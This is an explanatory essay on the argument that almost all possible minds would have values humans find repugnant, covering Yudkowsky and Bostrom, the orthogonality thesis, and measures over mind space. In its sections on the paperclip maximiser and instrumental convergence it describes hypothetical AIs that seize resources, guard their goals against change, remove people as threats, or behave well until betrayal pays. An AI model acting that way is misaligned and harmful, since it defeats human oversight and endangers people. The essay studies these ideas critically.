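# Are almost all possible minds repugnant? The argument from the size of mind space and the fragility of human value

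## The argument and where it comes from

The conclusion of the argument from the size of mind space is that almost all possible minds capable of getting what they want would, if they got it, leave a world that humans find worthless or abhorrent. Possible minds are all those that could exist, including ones that evolution never produced and nobody has built. The argument took shape in the 2000s among writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it in a long series of blog posts, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford.

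The usual example is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The machine would bear people no malice, but they are made of matter it could turn into paperclips. Many readers think this would be a stupid thing for a superintelligence to do. The LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer* replies that it would be stupid for a human, who would lose life, love and variety, but the machine values none of these, and changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips.

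The paperclips are only an example. An AI built to eliminate cancer could do so by killing everyone, and one that took smiles as a proxy for happiness could cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

In this argument, a *mind* is any system that holds information about its surroundings and acts on it intelligently. There is no agreed definition, as Yampolskiy (2014) acknowledges in *The Universe of Minds*, but he proposes "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment". He treats minds as programs, so a brain, a software copy of that brain and an AI built from scratch all belong to the same collection. A system counts as a mind whether or not it is conscious. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a "capable" mind has a lot of it.

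A *value system* is whatever ranks outcomes for a mind from worse to better. If the ranking is consistent enough, a *utility function* can represent it: a rule U that gives every outcome a number, and a higher number to the outcomes the mind prefers. For the paperclip maximiser, U is just the number of paperclips. A mind that does not know for certain what its actions will lead to can weigh the outcomes by their probabilities:

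expected utility of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action) × U(outcome)

An expected utility maximiser weights the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the largest sum. If its utility is the number of paperclips made, it will choose a plan with a one-in-ten chance of yielding 2,000 paperclips and otherwise none, an expected 200 paperclips, over a plan that yields 100 for certain. A utility function describes a person only roughly, because people have competing drives and ideals, and Bostrom's 2003 paper allows that they may have no top goal at all.

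*Optimisation* means searching for outcomes that score high by some standard and working to bring them about. A process that can search more options and move more matter pushes the world further towards those outcomes. Natural selection optimises too, although it is not a mind.

### The early texts

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, whose paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* appeared in 1984. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without, and instead to survey what different systems can do (recognise a face, solve a problem, appreciate a poem) and then explain the mechanisms that let them do it. Philip Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*, reports that Sloman expected "a very richly structured space", with thermostats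 near one of its many extremes. In the passages Ball quotes, Sloman does not estimate how common good or bad values are.

The study of the space of possible minds has gone on separately from the argument about values. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman described three decades of his work as a contribution to understanding the space that contains all minds, natural and artificial. Shanahan (2018) took the phrase from him in *The Space of Possible Minds* and asked how consciousness is distributed through that space. One can find mind space vast and interesting without drawing a gloomy conclusion from its size.

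Yudkowsky used the idea for a different purpose in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), to answer people who asked him what AIs would be like. He called this a trick question, because it assumes that AIs form a natural class. Humans do form one, because they share a brain architecture and members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much from one another. He asked readers to picture a map on which all humans fit inside a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, smarter than humans but still recognisably people, and around that is a larger region of whatever such minds might grow into. These regions lie inside a sphere of minds in general, and the sphere lies inside a still larger space of optimisation processes, which also includes natural selection.

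Readers of the post objected at once. One asked what "mind" meant, since the term included human brains, excluded evolution, and might or might not include AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Another, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected one of Yudkowsky's reasons. Yudkowsky had pointed out that animals, plants and bacteria all share a molecular machine, ATP synthase, and had said that two AI designs might differ more than a human differs from a petunia. Goetz answered that shared parts are weak evidence of overall similarity. Every English document contains the word "the", but this does not make *Hamlet* more similar to an English menu than an English novel is to a Russian one. His objection shows that the distance between two minds depends on what one chooses to compare.

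Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) added to the map of possible minds a judgement about which of them are worth having. He was arguing against a cosmopolitan optimism he had once shared, which held that the future can go its own way because alien minds will find great value in their own goals. He thought a galaxy of beings with incomprehensible pleasures and purposes could be a good outcome. But he argued that a future turns out well only if something in it works to make it so, and that the standard by which people would call it good is physically present only in human brains. If later minds don't inherit that standard, nothing will remain that would want to restore it. He added that losing any one of several components of human value, such as the dislike of endless repetition, would ruin the future even if all the rest survived.

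Bostrom brought the idea of mind space into academic philosophy in his 2012 paper. He wrote that human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but only because people judge difference by comparison with other people; their brains, side by side, would look almost the same. He expected artificial minds to be stranger than aliens. An alien that had evolved would plausibly care about food, injury, predators or offspring, and a social one perhaps about reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its one final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He then presented the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

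### The standard form

None of these authors set the argument out as a numbered list. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, complained of this in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), a criticism of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, he said, and still had not found "a clear logical argument". Anyone who wanted one had to construct it. A fair reconstruction from the texts above has four premises:

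1. The space of possible minds is vast, and human minds occupy a tiny part of it.
2. Capable minds can hold almost any goal.
3. Human value is complex: it has many parts, and no short description captures them.
4. Human value is fragile: a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values contains almost nothing of worth.

Conclusion: almost all capable minds hold values whose fulfilment humans would find worthless or abhorrent.

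The first two premises concern how widely minds vary. Variety alone would prove little, since minds could differ enormously in speed, memory and senses and still agree about what is worth doing. Premise 2 is that they need not agree. The acceptable set, or A, contains the value systems whose fulfilment humans would, on reflection, judge to contain substantial worth. The last two premises, complexity and fragility, are meant to show that A is narrow. If A were broad, minds could vary widely and their values would still often fall within it.

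The conclusion that almost all possible minds are repugnant is a claim about proportions, but the premises as they stand give no way to measure them. It also concerns what would happen if a mind's values were fulfilled, and a mind with dreadful values could lack the power to fulfil them.

### Three different claims

People who cite the argument often have something more alarming in mind than its conclusion. At least three claims travel together:

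- (a) Almost all of the space of possible minds is repugnant, meaning that it lies outside the acceptable set.
- (b) An AI that people build will probably be repugnant.
- (c) Such an AI would take control and harm us.

Claim (a) describes the space of possible minds, while claim (b) predicts what people will produce when they choose designs, goals, data and tests. The two can differ greatly. Almost all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but almost none of the strings in a library are, because writers do not pick letters at random. Inferring (b) from (a) therefore requires a premise about how AI developers arrive at a mind, either that their methods favour no part of the space over any other or that the developers aim at A too inaccurately to hit it.

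Bostrom saw the gap between the share of possible minds that have human-like values and the chance that an AI we build will have them. In *The Superintelligent Will* he listed ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, and two of them count against inferring that chance from the share. If the designers are competent, the machine will have the goal they meant it to have. If it starts as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though Bostrom warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. In either case the AI would be in or near the human cluster, however small that cluster is. On the other side, he argued that a machine that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is the right kind of premise for (b) because it concerns what builders find easy, and it would support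 (b) equally well if mind space were small.

The paperclip maximiser has two readings, each describing a different way the builders' aim can fail. In Bostrom's 2003 version, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. AI researchers now call this an outer alignment failure. According to LessWrong's entry, Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the builders give the AI one goal, but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. This is now called an inner alignment failure. (Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips on a mailing list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper, but who had the idea first is unsettled.) How likely either failure is depends on facts about engineering.

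In a reply to Yudkowsky, an economist blogging at Econlib (2016) objected that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice, humans included. An alarming conclusion requires a different premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. The economist accepted that premise, but only because many governments will make un-nice AIs on purpose, and found the prospect no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. So (b), or something close to it, can be true for reasons unrelated to mind space.

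Claim (c) requires further assumptions, because a repugnant AI that is weak, or that other agents can hold in check, would do little harm. To take control and cause serious harm, the AI must have enough power to overcome resistance, it must have goals that more resources would help it achieve, and taking those resources must advance those goals more than leaving people alone would. Bostrom argued for all three conditions. In 2003 he thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would be so far ahead in planning and technology that nobody could stop it. In 2012 he added the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that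 it had made 32 good ones, if doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

Bostrom also qualified the thesis in ways that matter for (c). An agent without efficient technology for expansion may find that gathering more resources is not worth the effort. An agent among rivals of similar strength may find the resources already taken, and Bostrom admitted that strategy between powerful agents was something "we do not currently fully comprehend". He could also imagine a situation in which a pi-calculating machine's best way to get more digits was to promote human welfare. The machine would behave well until it expected to get more digits by destroying people.

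An AI with entirely human goals could also do harm. One of the dangers Bostrom listed in 2003 was a superintelligence that faithfully serves the small group who commissioned it. Everyone outside that group could suffer badly.

### What each author asserted

Sloman made none of the three claims, at least in the passages that Ball reproduces. Yudkowsky's 2008 post is closer in subject but not in what it claims. Its moral is to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space", and his positive claim is that, for almost any consistent property, the space contains a mind that has it. He supports this with a calculation about minds that a trillion bits can specify. A reader may infer that the space contains minds with bad values, but Yudkowsky does not say what share of it they fill.

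Among the early texts, *Value is Fragile* comes closest to (a), in a remark about how "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would behave. The remark is about only one trait, the human appetite for novelty, which Yudkowsky thought nearly all such maximisers would lack. His main thesis is a conditional forecast that if the chain of inheritance from human morals breaks, the future will "with very high probability" end up "looking dull". This is stronger than (a), because it is about what will happen, and weaker than (b), because Yudkowsky does not say in the post how likely the chain is to break. He also assumes that whatever replaces human values will have the power to shape the future, so he gives no argument for the first half of (c).

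Bostrom's claims are mostly about possibility and risk. In 2003 he called it "perfectly possible" that a superintelligence would have an arbitrary goal, and in 2012 he wrote that the pi-calculator was "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build than a machine with humane values. The 2012 claim is close to (b) but weaker, since people may not build what is easiest to build. He went furthest on (c), writing that an agent with such a goal would have reason, in many situations, "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system", and noting that human beings might be such threats. All of this assumes that the agent is superintelligent and in a position to act.

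The phrase "almost all possible minds are repugnant" is a summary of the argument and does not appear in Yudkowsky's two posts or Bostrom's two papers. The word "repugnant" is harsher than the originals. Yudkowsky called a future without human values "dull" and "pointless", which describes a universe full of paperclips better than one full of cruelty.

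## What "almost all" means in a space of minds

Almost all lottery tickets lose. The statement has a clear meaning because there are finitely many tickets and each has the same chance, so anyone can divide the losers by the total. The space of possible minds has no agreed total, and nobody has settled what should count as one mind rather than two. A statement about a share of it therefore requires a *measure*, a rule that gives each part of the space a number between 0 and 1, gives the whole space 1, and gives parts that do not overlap the sum of their separate numbers. With a measure in hand, the conclusion of the argument becomes a claim about a fraction:

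share of repugnant minds = (measure of capable minds outside A) ÷ (measure of all capable minds)

As before, A is the acceptable set. The denominator includes only capable minds, so on most measures it excludes nearly everything. Most strings of computer code, for example, do nothing useful, so they count neither for nor against the conclusion.

### A trillion bits

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky made the space finite by considering only minds whose makeup can be described in a trillion bits or less. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a trillion of them fill about 125 gigabytes. There are two to the power of a trillion strings of exactly that length, a number with roughly 301 billion digits. Yudkowsky warned against generalising about all minds because any such claim has that many chances to be false. He wrote that a claim that at least one mind does something has just as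 many chances to be true.

Many of the strings in Yudkowsky's space describe no mind, so the calculated figure is closer to an upper bound than a count. The chances are also not independent, because a single law of logic can settle a question for every program at once. For example, no program can correctly determine whether each possible program will ever stop running. This limit applies to every string in Yudkowsky's space and would also apply in a larger one.

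Exceptions do not refute the claim that almost all minds are repugnant, because it is not a claim about all minds. Suppose that one string in 2^100 described a saint. The number of saints in the space would then have about 301 billion digits, but saints would still make up less than one part in 10^30 of the space. Yudkowsky's warning, as he worded it, therefore does not apply to a statistical claim.

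His reason for distrusting generalisations about minds also applies to the claim that almost all of them are repugnant. He thought that people generalise about minds mainly by imagining what they would do in the mind's place, which generally gives the wrong answer. Picturing a crowd of strange machines and judging most of them dreadful is no better. To work out what fraction of minds have acceptable values, we would need to know how many of the strings describe such minds. Two to the power of a trillion is at most the denominator of that fraction, and the size of the space does not settle the numerator.

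### Infinitely many minds

The limit of a trillion bits is arbitrary, and Yampolskiy sets no limit. He treats minds as programs, so each mind is a finite string of bits and corresponds to a whole number. To show that there are infinitely many, he imagines a mind whose favourite number is N and copies it with the favourite number changed to N + 1, then N + 2, and so on. Adding a delay of one nanosecond after every computing step, then two, then three, also produces an endless series of minds. The minds form a countable infinity, which means that one could put them all in an endless numbered list.

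No measure of the usual kind treats all the members of such a list equally. The measures of the individual minds must add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if each mind gets the same positive number, however small, and to zero if each gets zero. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, mentions that some mathematicians have defended a weaker rule, which requires measures to add up correctly only for finitely many parts. Every mind can then have measure zero while the whole space has measure 1. Shackel warns that the resulting theory of probability may be too poor to be useful.

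The share of minds that are repugnant also depends on the order in which they are listed. The natural way to find a share of an infinite list is to go along it and see what value the running proportion approaches. In the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the proportion of even numbers approaches a half. If the list is reordered as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, it still contains every number, but the proportion of even numbers approaches a third. The same reordering is possible for minds, because Yampolskiy's trick with favourite numbers turns one acceptable mind into infinitely many, and does the same for a paperclip maximiser. A complete list of minds could therefore have 99 repugnant minds for every acceptable one, or 99 acceptable minds for every repugnant one.

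Yampolskiy remarks that human minds, about 100 billion so far, are only a small subset of fixed size in an infinite landscape. This is true, but any finite collection makes up a zero share of an infinite one, including all the paperclip maximisers anyone has described. The comparison that matters is between two infinite collections, and it has no answer until someone chooses an order or a set of weights. Yampolskiy suggests ordering minds by the numbers that encode them. This is reasonable, but the numbers depend on the programming language. He also points out that Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program is a mind. Even with a fixed order, nobody could go down the list and count the minds.

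### Four ways of counting

Four measures come up in this debate, explicitly or implicitly. One uses K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of a utility function U, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies U.

| Measure | How it counts | What takes up most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over programs of a fixed length | Every string of N bits counts once | Strings that no shorter program could produce, unless the machine ignores part of each string |
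| 2^-K(U) over utility functions | A goal's weight doubles for each bit saved in its shortest description | Goals with short descriptions |
| Uniform over the weights of a neural network | Every setting of the network's adjustable numbers counts once | Behaviours that many different settings produce |
| Uniform over behaviours | Every possible way of matching outputs to inputs counts once | Behaviours with no pattern |

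What a typical program of fixed length N looks like depends on whether programs use all their bits. If every bit affects what the program does, the typical program is mostly arbitrary detail, because most strings have no description shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But many programs finish early and ignore the rest of the string. A program that reads only its first k bits accounts for 2^(N−k) of the 2^N strings, or a share of 2^-k. Short programs then dominate, and a plain count gives nearly the same answer as weighting by simplicity. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two critics of forecasts of AI catastrophe, published an essay about counting arguments in 2024, and a commenter on it called the two methods "two sides of the same coin" for this reason.

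Counting a network's settings can give very different proportions from counting its behaviours, as a single artificial neuron shows. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, each on or off. It adds a number w1 if the first input is on, a number w2 if the second is on, and always adds a number b. It fires if the total is above zero. There are four combinations of inputs and hence 2^4 = 16 possible behaviours. Two of these are constant, always firing and never firing, so they make up 2/16, or 12.5%, of the behaviours. If w1, w2 and b are instead drawn at random, each evenly between −1 and 1, the two constant behaviours account for 13/24 of the settings, about 54%. No setting makes the neuron fire when exactly one input is on and only then.

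Even for a fixed network, anyone who counts settings must also choose how to weight them. The usual number format in computers has as many values between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/2 and 1. Giving every storable value the same chance therefore concentrates the settings near zero, whereas an even spread along the number line does not. Belrose, replying to critics of the essay, pointed to the random numbers engineers use to initialize a network. Drawing settings this way gives a probability distribution over the functions the network might compute, and she thinks this gives "simplicity" a meaning relevant to real networks. Nobody has calculated what share of a large network's settings would make a capable mind, let alone an acceptable one.

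A uniform count of behaviours is easy to define but hard to use for the argument, because almost all behaviours are incompetent and the argument concerns the few that are not. With two possible actions in each of 100 situations, there are 2^100 behaviours, and in nearly all of them the action in one situation has nothing to do with the action in the next. A system drawn this way would make no paperclips, because its actions would look random. Belrose stressed that the essay's own example counts functions, not programs. In that example, a uniform count wrongly predicts that trained networks should fail on every problem they have not seen.

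### Random utility functions

One can also measure goals instead of minds. Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment and mathematics, defines a random utility function as one drawn by some simple probability measure over a space of "formal, compact specifications". In its example, each specification is a computer program that takes a description of an outcome and returns its utility as a rational number. The chance of drawing a program U is 2^-K(U), where K(U) is the program's Kolmogorov complexity.

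Arbital defines complexity of value as the thesis that, with very high probability, the attainable outcome ranked best by a random utility function has almost no goodness. This is a much stronger claim than the premise of the same name in the standard argument, which is only that human values have no short description. If Arbital's thesis is true, a superintelligence with a random utility function would very probably be morally equivalent to a paperclip maximiser.

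Arbital lists several ways to amend the measure, each of which changes what the claim covers. One is to account for programs that never halt. A program that runs forever on some outcome returns no number for it, so it doesn't specify a utility function over all outcomes. Another is to stop extremely simple programs from taking almost all of the probability. A third is to require that an agent could actually pursue the goal, with feasible computation and within the laws of physics. For example, a goal might award a point if a scrambled code of the exact state of the world begins with a thousand zeros. The program is short, so the measure gives the goal a lot of weight, but if the scrambling is good, an agent can do no better than try states one by one. Arbital's list ends with "etcetera", so it doesn't fully define the measure.

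Arbital rules out two other readings of the phrase. One is a utility function picked from the agents that actually exist anywhere in the universe. Because the claim is not about those agents, evidence about aliens or evolved minds would neither support nor refute it. The other is a function that gives every distinguishable outcome an independent random score between 0 and 1. Moving one atom would then change the score to an unrelated number, and learning about one outcome would not help an agent find a better one. No agent could pursue such a function efficiently, and the orthogonality thesis covers only goals that agents can pursue.

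Other work, such as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), uses something close to the version with independent scores. The paper defines a randomly generated utility function by conditions on the distribution it comes from. The main condition is symmetry: swapping the scores of different outcomes does not change the probabilities. Another is that functions with the same score for every outcome have probability zero. Independent random scores meet both conditions. The weights 2^-K(U) are not symmetric, because a goal that singles out an easily described outcome gets more weight than one that singles out an intricate outcome. A result about random agents under one definition therefore need not hold under the other.

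### The weight of simple goals

Under 2^-K(U), the size of the space hardly matters. Consider a crude language in which each goal is a string of bits, with a 1 before every bit to show that it is coming and a 0 at the end. A string of n bits then costs 2n + 1 bits to write. There are 2^n such strings, so together they weigh

2^n × 2^-(2n+1) = 2^-(n+1)

The empty string gets 1/2 of the weight, the two one-bit strings share 1/4, the four two-bit strings share 1/8, and so on. The 1,023 strings shorter than ten bits hold 99.9% of the weight, and the infinitely many goals encoded by longer strings share the remaining 0.1%.

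A more efficient language than this one would put more of the weight on long descriptions. But in any such language the weights 2^-K(U) add up to no more than 1. This follows from Kraft's inequality, and Hutter (2007) uses it in *Algorithmic information theory* to justify treating the weights as probabilities. So for any share of the weight we choose to neglect, however small, a finite list of goals holds the rest. Adding any number of goals with long descriptions would barely change the shares.

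Readers of Belrose and Pope's essay argued about this point. One asked what counting adds once possibilities are weighted by simplicity. Counting works for a lottery, this reader wrote, because every ticket is equally likely to win. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, and yet one can be very confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another reader replied that one multiplies the number of cases by their relative probability. Both are right, but accepting the reply means giving up the intuition that made the argument attractive, that human goals are vastly outnumbered.

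The claim then rests on the simplest goals being worthless, which is plausible. The same discussion gave "blackness" as an example of the simplest possible goal, and a universe made as black as possible would contain nothing that anyone values. Other candidates, such as copying some short pattern as many times as possible, are no better. But this argument depends on examining particular goals, and it would work just as well if there were only a thousand possible goals.

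The utility function that gives every outcome the same score also causes trouble. Its program is very short, and in the crude language above it might well be the empty string, with half of the total weight. An agent with that function would have no reason to make anything black or cover anything in paperclips, because the present world fulfils its goal as well as any other outcome. The share of repugnant minds can change from nearly 100% to about half depending on whether one calls this acceptable, repugnant or not a goal at all. The 2025 paper on power-seeking excludes such functions by assumption, and Arbital's amendment against extremely simple programs would reduce their weight. Both are sensible choices, but here they affect the answer far more than the size of mind space does.

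### Changing the language

K(U) depends on the programming language, or reference machine, but switching languages changes it by at most an additive constant. Suppose a goal has a short program in Python. To run it in another language, one can put a Python interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter takes c bits, the goal's complexity in the second language exceeds its complexity in Python by at most c, and c is the same for every goal. A similar interpreter works in the other direction. Hutter says this result, the *invariance theorem*, is often regarded as the birth of the field.

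If a goal's description length differs by up to c bits between two languages, its weight under 2^-K(U) can differ by a factor of up to 2^c, which is about 10^30 when c is 100. This makes little difference to a goal whose description takes a million bits, since its weight is negligible in either language. But the goals with the most weight have short descriptions, of perhaps ten or twenty bits, and an extra 100 bits would make their weight negligible too. Changing the language can therefore completely change which goals have the most weight.

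One can also abuse this freedom by designing a language in which a single symbol stands for a complete specification of human values, which would put human values among the most heavily weighted goals in the space. The theorem still holds, but the constant c is enormous because the interpreter has to contain the whole specification. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a related objection to arguments from simplicity. A short description implies a high probability if the language gives short codes to likely hypotheses, but then "simple" just means "likely", and intuitions about which goals are simple don't show which goals are likely.

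Another drawback of K is that, as Hutter notes, one can approximate it from above but not compute it, because someone might always find a shorter program. A variant named after the mathematician Leonid Levin adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, which makes the quantity computable and penalises slow programs. This variant gives yet another ordering of goals, and it only partly addresses the worry about feasibility raised on Arbital, since a program can score outcomes quickly even when the high-scoring ones are impossible to find.

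### Chords in a circle

Choosing a measure was already a problem in the nineteenth century. Many people had hoped to choose one using the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of them. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand challenged this principle with a geometry puzzle. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge. If a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

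- *Random endpoints.* Turn the triangle so that one corner lies at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
- *Random distance from the centre.* A chord is longer than a side if it passes within half a radius of the centre. If every distance up to a full radius is equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
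- *Random midpoint.* The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint lies inside a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The three methods give different answers because each spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities. Shackel explains that calculation can't settle which answer is right, because a set of chords, unlike a stretch of a line, has no natural measure, so we have to borrow one by matching the chords with points or distances. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and he thinks that for any answer between 0 and 1, some way of matching would probably give it.

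Marinoff (1994) made one of the two main attempts to rescue the principle of indifference. In *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, he held that the question is vague and that each clear version, which specifies how the chord is drawn, has its own consistent answer. Shackel objects that the principle was supposed to handle ignorance of the procedure, so it is no help if someone has to name the procedure first. For a claim about the share of mind space, however, Marinoff's approach is good enough. Someone can claim "almost all, by this measure", and prove it where possible, without claiming anything about what is likely to happen. Shackel's objection becomes a problem when somebody wants to use that share as a probability.

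The physicist E. T. Jaynes, by contrast, thought Bertrand's problem had one right answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) he listed the three ways of spreading the probability and asked which was correct. As Shackel recounts his solution, Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should not depend on them. If someone tosses long straws onto a floor where two circles overlap, the probabilities for the two circles have to agree, and this requirement fixes the answer at 1/2. Shackel replies that Jaynes has solved the problem of the straws but not Bertrand's, because nothing in Bertrand's question links the chords of one circle to those of another.

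Jaynes's method would help with mind space if some change obviously should not affect the shares. Changing the programming language is the natural candidate, since nobody thinks a mind's value depends on the notation, but it changes the weights 2^-K(U) by the factor of 2^c. Another candidate is symmetry between outcomes, as in the 2025 paper. If there are n outcomes, g of them good, and no ties, a random utility function ranks a good outcome highest with probability g/n. But this probability depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. With only two, "humanity flourishes" and "humanity does not", it is 1/2. Splitting the bad outcome into ten, according to what replaces humanity, lowers it to 1/11. Counting every arrangement of atoms separately would presumably make it vanishingly small.

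Belrose and Pope make the same objection using dice. A die lands on each face a sixth of the time because people make dice to do so. If all the orientations in which a die might come to rest were equally likely, it would often end up balanced on a corner. They also discuss, but don't accept, a narrower principle defended by the philosopher Michael Huemer, which applies indifference only to the variables that explain the others. This principle would rule out treating all behaviours as equally likely, because a network's settings explain what it does. It would not support treating all settings as equally likely either, because the way the network came about explains its settings.

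### Do all reasonable measures agree?

Defenders of the argument can accept that the exact share is arbitrary and still say that it is always small. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that one always needs some measure, but that most goals differ from human ones on every measure that seems reasonable or that people can define reasonably well. To give human values a large share, someone would have to write them into the measure, as in the language with a special symbol for them.

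The reply is that "nearly all measures" is another "almost all" claim. There are infinitely many measures on mind space, so talking about a share of them requires a measure over measures. Shackel examined this step for the chords and called it *meta-indifference*. Someone who does not know which measure to use might weight them all equally and take the average. But equal weighting requires a measure on the set of measures. There is no more reason to think this set has a natural measure than there was for the set of chords, so Bertrand's paradox recurs at this level and again at the next.

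Against a claim about most measures, the rejoinder succeeds. It does not show that the shares vary much among the measures that people have a reason to use, and the defender's better argument involves no counting of measures at all. Hutter lists an inequality that holds, up to an additive constant, for every computable probability distribution P and every object x:

K(x) ≤ K(P) − log₂ P(x)

The idea behind it is that a distribution can serve as a code. Once someone has described P, they can give short names to the objects that P makes likely and long names to the rest, so that x gets a name of about −log₂ P(x) bits. If P were simple and made x likely, x would have a short description. Put a particular human value system V in the place of x and rearrange:

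P(V) ≤ 2^(K(P) − K(V)), up to a constant factor

Suppose V takes at least a million bits to specify and P takes a thousand. Then V's share is at most about 2^-999,000. For V to get a share of one half, the measure must take about a million bits to describe. This gives "not built around human values" a definite meaning, and the defender's claim holds for every simple computable measure, so there is no need to survey them. Changing the language barely affects this result if the interpreter is much shorter than a million bits. The specially designed language doesn't meet that condition, because its interpreter is as long as V.

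The result is still weaker than the argument's conclusion. It assumes that human values have no short description (premise 3). It also applies to only one value system at a time, and the acceptable set A may contain very many. For example, strings that begin with a 0 make up half of all long strings, even though nearly all of them are too irregular to have a short description. Similarly, if a value system could differ from V in most of its details and still lead to a future of substantial worth, A could be large even though each of its members is rare. Premise 4, fragility, is the only premise that rules this out.

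The inequality also does not limit what a complicated process can produce. If a process takes in a lot of information about people, K(P) is large, and the bound allows human-like values to be common among its results. Selection can also make rare things common, as evolution did with legs, and Carlsmith (2023) warns in *Scheming AIs* that counting arguments can go wrong by neglecting selection.

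## Whether intelligence limits what a mind can want

Acceptable values could be common among capable minds even if they are rare in mind space as a whole. If only decent minds could become very capable, paperclip maximisers would be too weak to pose much of a threat. People who rule this out usually cite the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

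### What the thesis claims

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where each point is a possible agent. His "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complicated goals. To count as having a goal, an agent might also need enough processing power for the goal to affect its decisions. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, Bostrom added that the thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

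Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute, gave a fuller defence in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He conceded that the literal thesis is false, so he excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He claimed that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal, but not that an agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely over time.

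Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the claim that intelligence does not limit what a mind can want from a strong one. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. In the weak form, some possible agent pursues paperclips without being paid. In the strong form, this agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the task itself. It needs no blind spot or added complication, and can be at least as good at making paperclips as we would be for the money.

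A commenter on the Arbital page asked what counts as a goal. Defenders of the thesis exclude circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. If later discoveries ruled out more goals, defenders could exclude those too. But if "goal" comes to mean whatever a powerful agent can want, the thesis would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about what such agents can want.

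### The case for it

Bostrom drew on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, a mind could learn every fact and still want what it wanted before. Bostrom also gave three ways the orthogonality thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong. An agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override whatever motivation its beliefs produced. A mind might be extremely intelligent without acquiring any beliefs that motivate on their own. Or an artificial system might work so differently from a person that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

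Armstrong argued from examples of agents that would accept any goal. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagined giving a similar super-agent some goal G and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would serve G. If the super-agent would succeed, the machine is possible even though the super-agent isn't. Anyone who denies the thesis for G must hold that the super-agent would fail, that a rich and highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years to try, and that no training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with goal G.

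He was more cautious about machines that people could actually build, and claimed only to make the thesis more likely, without proving it. One of his arguments uses an *oracle*, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the best one for G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal, though they might overlook plans that the human-level AI never thought to ask about. To reject the argument entirely, one would have to say that people can build superintelligences but not oracles, even though every superintelligence must predict consequences.

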